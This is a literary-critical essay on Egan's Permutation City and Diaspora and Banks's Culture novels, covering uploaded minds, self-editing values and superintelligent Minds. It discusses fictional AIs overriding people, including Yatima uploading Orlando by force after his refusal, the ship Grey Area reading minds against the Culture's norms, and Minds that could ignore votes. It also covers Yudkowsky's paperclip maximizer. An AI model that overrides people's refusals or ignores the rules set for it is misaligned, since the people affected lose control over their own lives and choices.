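Durham's other evidence is personal experience. He believes he has lived many times as a Copy, and that each time someone shut him down he woke with a different explanation of what he had been through. In *Re: Permutation City*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) said it bothered him that the theory came from one character's personal experience. Durham's psychiatric history is another reason for doubt. According to the file that Riemann's staff compile, he entered a psychiatric hospital in 2035 and had corrective brain surgery in November 2045, so he would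 have been a patient in June 2045, when the experiments take place.

### A refuge that should not need launching

By 2050 Durham is offering rich Copies places in a refuge based on the dust theory, for two million ecus (the novel's European currency) each. His plan uses a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change according to the same simple rules. This one keeps building more of itself, so the computer it makes up never stops growing. Durham will run its first moments on ordinary hardware, with the Copies inside, and then switch it off. If the dust theory is true, the later moments exist anyway, and no government can confiscate them. The inhabitants call their new world Elysium. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell 2000), a study in *Science Fiction Studies*, describes how the flesh-and-blood Durham then kills himself by disembowelment, expecting to go on as his Copy.

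In his 1998 review *Simulated Leibniz*, Shalizi noticed that the launch makes no sense, because if the theory is true, Elysium already exists in the dust and nothing Durham does on Earth can add to it. He thought the storytelling was strong enough to carry readers past the problem. Egan's defence is that some people faced with such an idea would become passive and others would act anyway, and he chose the more interesting story.

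Durham also wants proof that he is sane. He starts the automaton in a "Garden-of-Eden configuration", a state that no earlier state could have produced. He reasons that if he can trace his history back to that state, it must be his only possible history, unlike the histories of his earlier lives.

In 2009 Egan added a correction from the mathematician Yair Glasner. By a theorem of Moore and Myhill, an automaton has Garden-of-Eden states only if some of its states have more than one possible predecessor. For a machine with a finite number of states, this follows from counting. If one of ten states has no predecessor, the ten lead to at most nine states, so at least two must lead to the same one. Durham's world has a first moment because it starts in a Garden-of-Eden state, so he may not be able to trace his way back to that moment with certainty.

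### Peer's passions and Riemann's guilt

Peer cannot afford a place in Elysium, so he and his lover Kate pay the city's designer to hide them in the inefficiencies of its software. By then he has been editing himself for years. He was originally David Hawthorne, who died in a climbing accident at forty-six, too young to have become rich. As a Copy in the virtual slums, he wanted to shut himself down because he still felt that only the physical world mattered. Kate showed him a program that would find his misgivings and remove them with the smallest possible change to his brain. He called it "a do-it-yourself lobotomy" and ran it only after arguing with her for hours about whether imposing acceptance on himself was the same as coming to accept something.

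Afterwards he was content, and he took a new name. He went on to delete many of his jealousies, vanities and feelings of guilt. He could go from studying Sumerian archaeology to cooking lavish simulated feasts to practising karate within a few days. Some of his values and tastes survived, and so did his will to live. He could not tell whether this was enough to make him Hawthorne, so, as Egan writes, he "made the conscious decision to let that be enough".

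Hawthorne had a reason for thinking his new life worthless. The program deleted that reason, which nobody had answered, and whatever in him might have objected to the deletion. His contentment afterwards is therefore poor evidence that he chose well, because the program would have made him content whether or not he had.

Peer has an eternity to fill in Elysium, so he has his *exoself*, the unconscious software that supervises his mind, give him new passions at random. Egan calls them "prosthetic interests". (Yudkowsky later objected to one of them, carving table legs.) Farnell argues that these interests must eventually fail, because someone who lives forever will run out of new things to do. But Peer can also edit himself not to mind repetition. Back on Earth, he once removed any desire for food, sleep, company or a change of scenery, then spent what felt like an eternity climbing down an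 endless skyscraper, which was the purest joy he could imagine.

Peer narrows his own mind much as Vinge's Emergents narrow the minds of the Focused, but he does it by choice and can reverse it.

Riemann has the same powers but refuses to use them to remove his guilt, which hurts him more than anything else. As a young man he killed a woman named Anna, and nobody ever suspected him. He had the marks of surgery edited out of his scan but kept a scar on his forearm that reminds him of her. He has the excuse that the man who committed the crime is dead, and he watched that man's cremation, but this does not help. In Elysium he relives the killing again and again, and each time he cuts a mark into a body that always heals. Farnell thinks this shows that a Copy can suffer, though more from guilt than from physical pain.

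Riemann still holds human values. His remorse is about a real person, and he keeps it although he could remove it in a moment. The remorse helps no one, because Anna is dead and there is no one in Elysium he could make amends to.

Peer is the harder case. His random passions alone don't make him inhuman, since nobody chooses to like music or the sea. But people's passions are usually tied to other people and to other parts of their lives. A cook wants someone to enjoy the meal, and if the cook stops cooking, someone goes hungry. Peer can lose an interest overnight without anybody suffering for it. The most human thing about him is that he followed Kate into Elysium because he wanted to be with her, which he was unsettled to discover. He keeps his human values only as long as he chooses not to edit them, and those values are his only reason not to. In the end, according to Farnell, he stops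 pretending that he has remained one person through all the changes.

In 2009 Egan told Russell Blackford that his basic ideas about how software people will manipulate themselves seemed "logically unavoidable". He is convincing that software people could edit themselves, since a mind stored as data can in principle be altered as data, but less convincing that it would be easy. A program would need a record of which of trillions of connections make up a particular desire and what else depends on them, and Egan simply supplies Kate's program with one. People also wouldn't necessarily use the ability as Peer does. Riemann doesn't, and neither does the programmer Maria Deluca, whose Copy holds on to human habits in Elysium.

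### The Lambertians explain themselves

Maria built the beginnings of Elysium's other inhabitants. On Earth she spends money she does not have on the Autoverse, a simulated universe with its own simple chemistry. Its atoms behave a little like carbon, oxygen and hydrogen, and everything in it follows from a few fixed laws. Copies, by contrast, contain no physics at all, because their programmers put in the behaviour of each organ by hand. Maria calls them a cheat, although she would rather be a "software mongrel" than dead.

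Enthusiasts had tried for sixteen years to get the Autoverse's one bacterium, *A. lamberti*, to adapt to anything before Maria succeeds. She feeds it a slightly altered sugar that should poison it, and one strain evolves a way to digest the poison but can no longer digest the original sugar, which would now kill it. Durham reads about the result and offers her thirty thousand dollars, plus the same amount in computing time, to design a planet and a first organism from which complex life might evolve. She assumes it is a thought experiment, because all the computers on Earth could run only about a tide pool of it. But Elysium's computer keeps growing, so the planet runs there.

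Evolution on the planet eventually produces the Lambertians, insect-like beings that think by computing together in swarms. Durham had hoped to meet real aliens. When the Elysians make contact and present themselves as the planet's creators, the Lambertians reject the idea because they have found an explanation of their world that needs no creator.

Egan told Carlos Pavón in 1998 that in the novel's cosmology, the laws of physics exist only insofar as they create or explain observers. The Lambertians' laws explain the Lambertians very well, and these laws begin to take over the grid on which Elysium runs. The grid had always expanded, but now it starts to decay. This is fatal to the Elysians, but Maria's Copy escapes in a second launch. Durham, tired after twenty-five lives, wants to stay and die, but then remakes himself as a new person who has merely inherited his memories.

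The Elysians were right about the planet's origin, since Maria designed it and Durham launched it. The Lambertians' theory is simpler and fits everything they can observe, but it is false about how their world began. Simplicity is normally just a reason to believe a theory, but here the simpler theory destroys Elysium, where people know the truth. Egan accepts that the ending is not very rigorous and contradicts the pure dust theory, under which Elysium should have lasted. He wanted to dramatize his feeling that the real universe is more coherent than the theory requires and that some deeper principle must be at work, so in effect the more orderly world wins.

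Farnell reads the ending as a contest between two kinds of artificial mind. Copies are top-down imitations of people, and they live among scenery they cannot affect. Early in the book Peer tears out his own heart to make a point, and it keeps beating in his hand. The Lambertians evolved from the bottom up, in a world that shaped them and that they can change, and Farnell concludes that they win both the argument and the territory. This reading fits the plot closely. He is less convincing when he says that digital code cannot capture human thought because people process information in an analog way. The Lambertians are as digital as the Copies, yet he treats them as alive. The difference is that the Lambertians run on consistent laws and the Copies on a patchwork of shortcuts, which better programming could change.

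It is hard to say whether the Lambertians share any human values. They are curious and want their explanations to be coherent. They do not set out to harm the Elysians, but they show no particular concern for them. One character warns against judging them by human standards. A person redesigned the bacterium they descend from, but nobody tried to give them a conscience.

Egan came to regret the evolution of the Lambertians, the book's simulated aliens, more than anything else in it. Billions of sentient creatures must struggle and die for evolution to get from microbes to intelligence, and some years later he decided that anyone who did this on purpose would be "utterly morally bankrupt". He wrote that an AI bred this way would have every right to despise its creators. The objection also applies to the program that made Hawthorne content. It tests and discards a few billion stripped-down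 versions of his brain, and Kate tells him not to let that bother him.

Little changes for people on Earth who never upload. Copies already run many of the biggest corporations and compete with the living for computing power. But they are slow and depend on living people to maintain the hardware, and Durham thinks the living will turn on them. Some successors escape by leaving, and nobody on Earth can confirm that they arrived. The original Maria stays in Sydney, and in the epilogue she goes to a dead-end street to remember Durham. Someone has painted a beautiful garden on a warehouse wall there, and the air still smells of a burst sewer.

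## Egan's Diaspora: a software civilization that outlives the flesh

Egan opens *Diaspora* (1997) in 2975, when whole communities have lived inside computers for nine centuries. Becoming software is new, expensive and frightening in *Permutation City*, but nobody in these communities finds life as software odd, and the main characters think having a body is strange and limiting. Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that he wanted an insider's view of such a world, without "an existential crisis every five minutes".

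### Fleshers, gleisners and citizens

Humanity has split into three main lineages. *Fleshers* still have biological bodies. *Gleisners* are software minds in human-shaped robots, which keep them in touch with the physical world. *Citizens* live purely as software in communities called *polises* and appear to one another as icons they design themselves. Yee (2000), in his review *Diaspora*, notes that some polises have charters that encourage life in simulated worlds, while others try to keep up with events outside.

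The fleshers are just as varied. The *statics* have kept bodies close to those of their ancestors, while the *exuberants* have rewritten their own genes, sometimes drastically. Publishers Weekly's review of *Diaspora* notes that these changes have made it hard for fleshers to communicate with one another. In the enclave of Atlanta, people called bridgers have altered themselves by small degrees, so that each group has neighbours it can understand.

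In an interview with Warburton, *The best books on Philosophical Wonder* (2020), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel picks out the "dream apes", who engineered language out of themselves. Egan never explains why. They can't reverse the change, because without language they could hardly plan how to get it back.

All these people descend from present-day humans. Most of the citizens' ancestors moved into the polises by choice, and no rival species or runaway invention takes over. Konishi, the polis where the story begins, lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, so it doesn't compete with the fleshers for land.

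### How Yatima is made

Yatima, the main character, has no parents. *Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter, which Egan also published separately, describes how the polis makes such a person (Egan, 1997). The conceptory, a non-conscious program, usually creates children for one, two or even twenty parents, but about every thirty years it creates an orphan.

The conceptory starts from a *mind seed*, a digital equivalent of a genome. The founders of the polis translated the first seeds from human DNA, replacing the biochemistry with rough equivalents and losing some human diversity. A seed has a billion fields, each holding one of 64 possible instructions. The conceptory treats the fields differently depending on how much information it has about them.

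| Fields | What the polis knows | What the conceptory does for an orphan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Only one instruction produces a working mind | Keeps that instruction |
| Trait | Several instructions are safe, with known effects on temperament, taste or fine structure | Picks a safe one at random |
| Indeterminate | Nobody has tried more than one instruction | Picks at random in a thousand of these fields and leaves the rest alone |

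There are 64¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a thousand fields, a number with more than 1,800 digits, and the conceptory can rarely predict what a new combination will do. Usually the only reliable way to find out is to run every computation the altered seed would run, which amounts to creating the mind. The citizens accept the risk because a polis that never tried anything new might stagnate.

The seed grows in a *womb*, a region of memory with a program that reads the seed over and over. The first instructions fill the memory with a regular wave pattern, like rows of identical sand dunes. More waves cross it at angles, and after forty of them the terrain varies from place to place. The womb then scatters a hundred copies of the seed across it. One instruction makes each copy skip to a part of its code determined by the terrain around it, so identical seeds begin to build different parts of a mind. Cells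 with the same DNA similarly become petals or stamens.

Next, small loops of code send meaningless pulses through a network in which almost everything connects to everything else. Other routines remove most of the junctions and keep those where enough pulses arrive together. They also extend any dead end that carries many pulses.

The young mind starts asking for data and gets thousands of error messages before an inborn bias leads it to the polis library. There it finds a picture of a lion with the word "lion", and calls up the picture repeatedly until the novelty wears off. Two drives, one to look for new things and one to look for patterns, keep it browsing. By the five-hundredth reading of the seed, it has ten thousand detectors for particular words and images. These form links, so that when the orphan sees a lion, it begins to expect the word "lion" and a chase. Later it can think of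 a lion when none is in view.

The orphan's output channels connect directly to its input channels, so when a few symbols take control of its output, it hears itself think, "Lion chasing antelope." It is about eight minutes old by outside clocks and does not know that it exists.

The library never responds to the orphan, so a drive to seek responses sends it wandering until it reaches a public square. Three citizens there, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, play a naming game with it. The orphan notices a fourth figure that moves whenever the orphan intends to move. It builds a simple model of what this figure wants, then uses a copy of the model to predict what Inoshiro will do. This fails because Inoshiro doesn't follow the orphan's plans. The copy's links to those plans wither, leaving the orphan with a rough model of someone else's mind.

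Later, Blanca takes the orphan to see gleisners nudge an asteroid that might hit Earth in three hundred thousand years. The orphan thinks the crowd expects the rock to jump about at random, as Blanca did in an earlier game, so it flies in front of the rock to show everyone the true path, which they already know. Gabriel asks the orphan why Inoshiro thinks it did this, and the orphan answers that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks.

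The orphan can be sure of the thoughts of only one figure, the fourth, Yatima. Its model of Yatima's beliefs duplicates everything it believes, so its mind drops the duplicate and connects the symbol for Yatima directly to its own beliefs. "I know what I'm thinking," says Yatima, and Inoshiro asks why anyone should care. The narrator, who has called the orphan "it" until then, now calls Yatima "ve", the pronoun that citizens use for one another.

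Schwitzgebel told Warburton that the philosopher Daniel Dennett inspired this chapter. Dennett explained consciousness through many processes competing in the brain, with no central observer. Egan gives the idea a detailed mechanism, though a story can't show that the mechanism would work.

The orphan passes the conceptory's 5,023rd test for self-awareness and immediately becomes a citizen. The womb becomes its exoself, which nobody else may alter. In Egan's account, this independence brings an "inalienable right to madness and suffering". A citizen who goes insane may be too damaged to ask for help or even to choose death, and no one can step in without the citizen's consent.

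Before the test, the orphan has no such protection. The conceptory would have ended the orphan's growth at the first sign of a fault, even though the orphan had already been bored, made friends and begged Blanca to play. Egan told O'Keeffe he worried that people might create conscious software without realizing it and make it suffer a lot. Konishi's exact definition of self-awareness doesn't remove that danger, because a human baby would probably fail the test but can certainly suffer.

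### Whether Yatima is human

Yatima's seed derives from human DNA, and ve learned to think from a library of human words and pictures. Even the wildest icons in the square keep the outline of a two-legged ape. Yee finds the characters "all recognisably human", though he complains that none of them really comes to life. Egan might not have taken "recognisably human" as praise, since he told Carlos Pavón that people who could reshape themselves would not spend centuries imitating us, and that many things central to our lives would vanish or look very different.

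Schwitzgebel avoids the problem by calling the novel's inhabitants "persons". In a second interview with Warburton, *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, he defines a person as someone who deserves the highest level of moral concern, whatever their species or material. This definition settles how to treat Yatima but leaves open how much of humanity has survived in ver.

The theologian Joseph Lenow (2021) is more doubtful. *Can We Imagine a Human Future?* contrasts Egan's mostly disembodied future with novels by Octavia Butler and Nnedi Okorafor, who pay attention to how societies form people's bodies. Lenow wants to ask how bodily practices make people human instead of where the limits of human nature lie. By that standard, a seed translated from DNA and an ape-shaped icon do little to make Yatima human, because Yatima has never shared a meal or nursed anyone who was sick.

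Lenow is right that much of human life depends on bodies, including most of what people do for one another. But part of his case rests on Christian theology, in which bodily practices make fellowship with a human Christ possible. Readers who don't share that theology need another reason to treat the body as essential. Yatima also becomes a self through the company of others. The orphan might have gone on describing lions to itself without the game in the square and the embarrassment over the asteroid.

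### The burst

As a young citizen, Yatima goes with Inoshiro to Atlanta, where they borrow abandoned gleisner bodies and make friends among the bridgers. Twenty-one years later, a lunar observatory detects gravitational waves from Lac G-1, a nearby pair of neutron stars. Astronomers had expected the two to collide in seven million years, but they will collide within days. Gamma rays from the collision will cause chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere that destroy the ozone layer, and little on the surface will survive the ultraviolet light and acid rain that follow.

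Yatima and Inoshiro return to warn the fleshers and offer to upload anyone who wants to come, using nanomachines that take the body apart as they read it. Yatima once saw a picture of this in the library, a calm, naked figure dissolving under a grey swarm. At a meeting in Atlanta, a diplomat from the statics suggests that the visitors have invented the danger to trick or force everyone into the polises.

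The fleshers' suspicion is mistaken but reasonable. Two strangers in robot bodies bring news that rests on measurements made by other machines, and the remedy they offer can't be undone. A polis that wanted to get rid of the fleshers could tell the same story. These fleshers die because of their distrust. Vinge's researchers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* made the opposite mistake, trusting what the machines showed them, and also died. Neither group could check the machines' claims in time. A long record of honest dealing might have helped the fleshers trust the warning, but most citizens had hardly spoken to a flesher in centuries.

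Some fleshers accept the offer, but many refuse. Yatima uploads Orlando Venetti, a bridger who had befriended the visitors, by force rather than let him die. Because Egan describes Orlando as a man of colour, Lenow thinks the scene echoes the violence done to Black people's bodies, and he objects that Egan does not explain Orlando's reasons for living in the flesh. Orlando lives on as a citizen and has a son, Paolo, but the reader later learns secondhand that the copy Yatima made has killed himself.

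In Konishi, nobody may alter a citizen's mind without consent, even to end years of madness. Yatima does not apply this rule to Orlando. Ve has a decent excuse, since Orlando is dying in a ruined city and may not be able to think clearly, and death can't be undone. But Orlando had already refused the life that Yatima gives him, and his refusal came from a settled way of life.

SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* entry says that the disaster destroys the minority who prefer to stay in the flesh. Software people replace biological ones and absorb a few survivors, but they do not cause the disaster. They had left the fleshers alone for centuries, and the gleisners had moved an asteroid to protect distant generations. Because a stellar disaster kills the fleshers and the machines try to rescue them, Egan never has to say whether the citizens would have been entitled to Earth if they had wanted it.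 He also avoids the harder case, in which the two peoples need the same resources and neither is about to die.

The burst does support an argument from safety. During the asteroid scene, Inoshiro jokes that one slip of the laser would make the fleshers die in pain, then assures the orphan that Konishi's citizens have backups all over the solar system. Inoshiro turns out to be right about who is at risk. Fragility is a good reason to keep a copy somewhere safe, but it doesn't show that life in software is better. A flesher could reasonably accept the danger as part of the life they prefer.

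### Outlooks

Citizens can change what they care about, as Peer could in *Permutation City*, where random passions gave him variety. Those who want to stay as they are can use an *outlook*, a program in the exoself that monitors their minds and corrects any drift from a chosen set of values and tastes.

Visitors to an art show in the novel can temporarily adopt an outlook that helps them appreciate the work, and Schwitzgebel describes how a character who does so suddenly notices the clouds. Other outlooks are harder to leave. Inoshiro, unable to bear what ve saw on Earth, adopts one that brings peace and that Schwitzgebel compares to Buddhism. Inoshiro's friends can only say goodbye, because the outlook is self-affirming and nobody who has adopted it can ever decide that another would be better.

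Suppose a citizen chooses among three outlooks and always moves to the one that currently seems best. B seems best to a citizen with outlook A, and C seems best to a citizen with either B or C. A citizen who starts with A therefore moves to B, then to C, and stays there. This shows only that C seems best to someone who already holds it. If a fourth outlook, D, also seems best to anyone who holds it, a citizen who started with D would stay there with equal confidence. Inoshiro's lasting calm is therefore weak evidence that the choice was wise, just as Peer's contentment was after his surgery.

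Schwitzgebel tells Warburton about a different case, in which a friend helps. One character tunes herself to love mathematics and becomes so absorbed in it that a friend suggests she turn that love down a little. She agrees, and is then somewhat surprised by the person she had been. The friend could persuade her because her outlook still let her listen. Without that, Schwitzgebel says, people might keep adjusting themselves deeper into a hole until they are "ecstatically counting blades of grass".

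Schwitzgebel thinks the novel raises the existentialists' question in its purest form, which he puts as "what can and should we want?" in a short recommendation of the book. Existentialists hold that people are free to work out what they value and pursue it. Bodies, jobs and short lives restrict how far ordinary people can do this, but Egan's citizens have few such limits. Schwitzgebel thinks Egan explores possible answers without committing to one, and calls the result mixed but closer to utopia.

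Citizens are free to choose new values, but they must use their old ones to choose, and the first of those came from the seed and the library. Yatima, for example, did not choose to be curious. Long before ve became self-aware, a structure called the infotrope was reacting to every gap in vis understanding.

The same inheritance best explains whatever human values the citizens have. They are plainly curious, and Yatima and Inoshiro go back to Earth out of concern for people who can do nothing for them. The peace inside the polises is weaker evidence of kindness, because people who cannot hurt one another do not need to be good to live in peace. The philosopher Toby Ord told Henderson, in *The best books on Big History* (2021), that violent crime there is against the laws of physics rather than the law. Nothing in the polises ensures that concern for outsiders will last, because an outlook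 preserves cruelty or indifference as reliably as kindness. According to LoPilato, in *In Praise of the Infodump*, many citizens respond to the loss of the fleshers by reprogramming themselves to value only pleasure and private pursuits.

### A thousand copies, and no empire

The citizens of Carter-Zimmerman polis want to know why the neutron stars collided so early, so they send a thousand copies of the polis to other stars. They go to explore rather than to found an empire. Egan compares a species bent on conquering the galaxy to "bacteria with spaceships". Living things spread because evolution favoured ancestors that did. People who can rewrite their own desires can remove the urge to spread, and citizens with safe homes and plenty of computing power have no practical reason to keep it.

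Egan makes a good case that advanced minds need not spread, but he doesn't show that none of them will. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred polises are content with a single home, but the last one copies itself every thousand years, and so do all its copies. After seven thousand years there are 128 of them, more than all the others combined. Selection works on polises too, as long as some of them reproduce and pass on the habit. Outlooks could keep a polis committed to restraint, but every polis would have to choose restraint first.

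Egan is equally critical of people who withdraw from the universe. On the planet Orpheus, the travellers find what look like floating carpets, each a single molecule weighing twenty-five thousand tons. A carpet's growth pattern happens to perform a computation, and creatures live inside that computation with no knowledge of the ocean around them. They resemble citizens who have forgotten the outside world, and a hazard they can't see could destroy them. Egan told Pavón that he wanted to show dangers in both directions, because abstract thought can also be the key to the physical world.

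### What is left to want

The travellers learn from a message left by an older civilization, the Transmuters, that a far greater burst is coming and that they can escape it only by moving to another universe. Yatima and Paolo, Orlando's son, follow the Transmuters through trillions of universes but find only what they left behind.

Then Paolo decides he has finished. As Schwitzgebel describes it to Warburton, Paolo has played through all the possibilities he sees in his own personality, so he says goodbye and ends his life. He could have given himself a new passion, as Peer would have done, and been just as eager the next morning, but he seems to think this would only start somebody else's life. His death is hard to call a failure, since he isn't in pain and has done everything he cares about.

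Yatima turns to mathematics and wants to find out what in vis own mind has stayed the same since the womb. Warburton brings up the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued that people in a perfect world would have nothing worthwhile to do except play games, in which they set up obstacles for themselves. Schwitzgebel thinks Egan leans slightly towards this view. But Yatima doesn't have to invent obstacles, because an unproved theorem is hard to prove whether or not anyone wants it to be.

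LoPilato compares Yatima to the orphans of Victorian novels, such as Jane Eyre, who start out ignorant of society's rules and eventually find a place in it. But Yatima ends up further from any society than anyone has ever been, still following the curiosity that the conceptory gave ver before ve had a name.

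## Banks's Culture: superintelligent Minds that keep humans in comfort

In *Diaspora*, most of the people who keep their biological bodies die. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, about thirty trillion people live in good health for three or four centuries, mostly in human bodies, while machines far cleverer than they are run nearly everything. The machines have taken over humanity's leading position without replacing or absorbing people.

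Banks (1954–2013), a Scottish writer who published his realistic fiction as plain Iain Banks, set nine novels and a few stories in the Culture, starting with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, Alan Jacobs (2009) quotes him telling CNN that the Culture was his "secular heaven" and that he would love to live there. Many readers feel the same. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* names Banks as the writer of utopias "to beat". Several technology founders, including Jeff Bezos, admire the books.

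Banks wrote in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) that the civilization began about nine thousand years ago, when ships and space habitats belonging to seven or eight humanlike species broke away from the states and companies that controlled them. The stories take place between about 1300 and 2100 AD, so the Culture's humans do not descend from people on Earth. Banks calls them human anyway, and they behave much like people who no longer have to work. In "The State of the Art", a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977, and its crew disagree about whether to intervene.

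### Who decides

Most people in the Culture live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across, each of which can eventually hold some fifty billion people. An AI at the centre, called the Hub, runs the ring's transport, factories, communications and library. The Hub is often a *Mind*, one of the superintelligent AIs that also run the starships. The largest ships carry millions of passengers but don't need any of them to operate. *Drones* are individual AIs with their own bodies and roughly human intelligence.

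| Kind of being | Intelligence | Usual occupation | Part in decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds | Far above human | Running ships and Orbitals | A vote, and control of the machinery that carries out the result |
| Drones | About human | Whatever interests them | A vote |
| Humans | Somewhat above present-day human | Play and hobbies, with some work for those who want it | A vote, and turns as liaison officers |
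| Simple machines | Too little to be conscious | Manufacturing and maintenance | None |

The Culture has no money, because people can have almost anything they ask for. It has no laws either, only manners, and nobody talks to people with bad manners. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a *slap-drone*, which follows them for life to prevent another killing. The hero of *The Player of Games* (1988) explains that people with slap-drones don't get invited to many parties.

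Politics in the Culture consists of referendums. Anyone may propose one on any subject, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub or similar machine usually carries out the decision, and humans take turns as liaison officers. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more someone wants power, the less they should get.

Although this sounds like direct democracy, Banks mentions nothing that could force a Hub to carry out a vote it thought foolish. If the inhabitants of an Orbital voted to drain a lake, they would have argued about it on a network the Hub runs, and they would need the Hub to run the pumps. Banks comes close to admitting the problem when he says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Jacobs concludes that all power lies with the Minds, and the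 philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, calls the arrangement a benevolent technocracy.

The Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire, is the best evidence that the votes matter. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the losing minority declared itself neutral and split off. Many never fully rejoined. But the machines also had votes, and passengers who disagreed with their ship presumably had to find another one.

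### What makes the Minds good

In the essay, Banks says that AI is probably inevitable for humanity too, if humanity survives. He admits that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with the people who made them, but thinks their designers might be able to make this less likely. For almost all of the Culture's history, existing AIs have designed the new ones, within broad limits. A new AI must want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and it must find its own existence and thinking rewarding.

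A mind could want everything on this list and still be indifferent to everyone else, so the Minds' kindness needs some other explanation.

Part of the explanation may be that the Minds have nothing to resent. Any dull job in the Culture goes to a machine too simple to be conscious. The AIs regard a computer that runs a factory as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Conscious minds only supervise, and do so because they enjoy it. Unlike the Emergents in *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Culture has machines for such work, so it never needs to use a mind as a tool. The AIs therefore have one less good reason to rebel, though this doesn't explain why they would look after anybody.

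Education may help too. Humans and machines in the Culture learn throughout their lives that they are lucky, and that others who deserve no less are still suffering elsewhere. But that lesson moves only those who already care about others to some extent.

Fetlińska (2018) reports in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that AIs in *Look to Windward* (2000) reflect the character of the species that first built them, however far they outgrow it. The builders have a selfish reason to take care over this, since they would be foolish to create a superior being that loathed them. Each generation of machines has passed on to the next a set of attitudes inherited from humans, though the Minds did not begin as scanned brains.

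Mistakes could also be passed on, and the Culture deliberately leaves some room for them. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, cites a passage in *The Player of Games* about how the Culture builds a drone. Part of the drone's character is unplanned and develops while its mind is being put together, and the Culture accepts this uncertainty for the sake of individuality. The few AIs that turn out badly can choose a redesign in which they cooperate, a more limited role, or supervised exile.

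Fetlińska thinks the Minds care for people mainly because the Minds resemble them in having strong emotions, depending on physical bodies and loving stories. In *Excession* (1996), one ship explains that it had a duty to get to know the people it carried, and that this soon leads to a fascination with them. Ships trade gossip about how former passengers' careers and love affairs turned out. This is a believable way for affection to grow, although some people are fascinated by others and still treat them badly. The Minds' interest in people also has to compete with better entertainment. They spend much of their spare time in what they call Infinite Fun, inventing and exploring universes with different physical laws. They keep watch on the real universe partly because their hardware is there and somebody could switch them off.

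### Whether an AI would find copying itself boring

Banks also had a more general reason for expecting AIs to be harmless. A *von Neumann machine* builds copies of itself, which build more copies, and could eventually turn the whole universe into copies if nothing stopped it. Banks asks where the fun would be in that, and says the Culture would take the question seriously. He argues that interest comes from turning the unknown into the known. A universe of identical copies would have nothing unknown left, so any "self-respecting AI" would find the project mad and, perhaps worse, boring. He suspects that only humans fear such machines, because they half understand the obsession.

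Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) challenges the step this argument depends on, though it is not about Banks. Yudkowsky values boredom as highly as Banks does, and lists it with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. But he doesn't expect other minds to have it automatically. People evolved to dislike repetition because ancestors who sometimes tried something new did better than those who never did, and people now want novelty for its own sake.

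Yudkowsky accepts that every intelligent agent has to explore to find better ways of getting what it wants, but he denies that it has to be bored. His example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

Suppose this machine has ten years and can make 1,000 paperclips a year. A year spent on research would double its output, and a second year would add another ten per cent. Without research, it makes 10,000 paperclips. With one year of research, it makes 2,000 a year for nine years, or 18,000 in all. With two years, it makes 2,200 a year for eight years, or 17,600. It therefore does research for one year and then makes paperclips in exactly the same way for nine, though it could still learn more. A machine with a thousand years would do the second year of research too. But eventually another year of research would reduce the total number of paperclips, so the machine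 would stop being curious, with no loss to its goal.

Minds may also differ about what counts as repetition. People don't get bored with breathing, and Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom an old game becomes new when its pixels change shade. A machine might find a copy of itself around a red star quite different from one around a yellow star. One commenter said that plenty of humans are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. If so, not all humans feel the kind of boredom Banks has in mind.

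Banks's argument works for the Minds because the AIs that designed them gave them a desire to understand. It doesn't work for AIs in general, and this is harder to notice because the word "self-respecting" excludes any AI that doesn't share the Minds' tastes. His reasoning shows why a designer might want to make a machine curious, but not that a machine would become curious unless it was designed to be.

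Banks does have a second defence. Self-copying machines occasionally appear in his galaxy, usually by accident, but they don't last long against minds with wider interests, which only want to adjust the machines' software a bit and befriend them. This defence works only if those minds are established before the copies spread. Old and powerful civilizations that already filled the galaxy might well stop the copies early, but in an empty galaxy the copies would meet no opposition. Egan's contented polises in *Diaspora* face the same difficulty.

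Even a mind with the curiosity Banks describes might be dangerous. In *Excession*, the ship *Grey Area* reads people's minds, which the Culture considers the worst possible manners. The other ships despise it and have given it an obscene nickname. The *Grey Area* is certainly interested in people, but that interest doesn't protect the privacy of their thoughts, which depends on a separate rule that the ship ignores.

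### AIs without a culture, and "sentient values"

In *Look to Windward*, several civilizations have experimented with building AIs that have none of their makers' attitudes or morals. The novel calls these perfect AIs. They *Sublime*, meaning they leave the material universe for hidden dimensions and do not return. Fetlińska calls the decision to Sublime "almost immediate", while the review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) says that such an AI will "always and immediately" make it. The review also quotes the novel's remark that the Culture, nearly alone, takes this as "almost a personal insult".

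Within the fiction, the perfect AIs' departure for the Sublime supports the idea that the Minds inherited their kindness. If concern for others came with intelligence, they would have it too, and some of them would stay to help. But an AI with no preferences would have no reason to leave, so if they all leave, they must have something in common, perhaps a curiosity that the Sublime satisfies better. Their departure is also a convenient sort of failure, because an AI without human attitudes that stayed and wanted to use the galaxy's matter for something would be much worse for everyone in it.

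Banks called Subliming "ultimately" selfish in a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published after Banks's death. The Culture could Sublime but stays to make the physical universe a better place. By his standards, then, a mind built without any culture's bias makes the selfish choice when it Sublimes.

This fits awkwardly with another remark in the same interview. When Jude Roberts asked Banks whether the novels celebrate the human, he replied that they celebrate what people call human values but which are "more like sentient values". He meant intelligence, empathy, altruism, promoting happiness and relieving suffering. The remark makes better sense as a claim about whom these values are for than as a claim that all sentient beings hold them, since his novels are full of exceptions. The Idirans fight to bring other species under their God, and the Affront in *Excession* are famous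 for their cruelty. But any being that can suffer has a stake in kindness, whatever its species or material, so the Minds can hold these values as fully as people do. By the definition used for the other novels, the Minds are bearers of human values, although Banks would have objected to the word "human".

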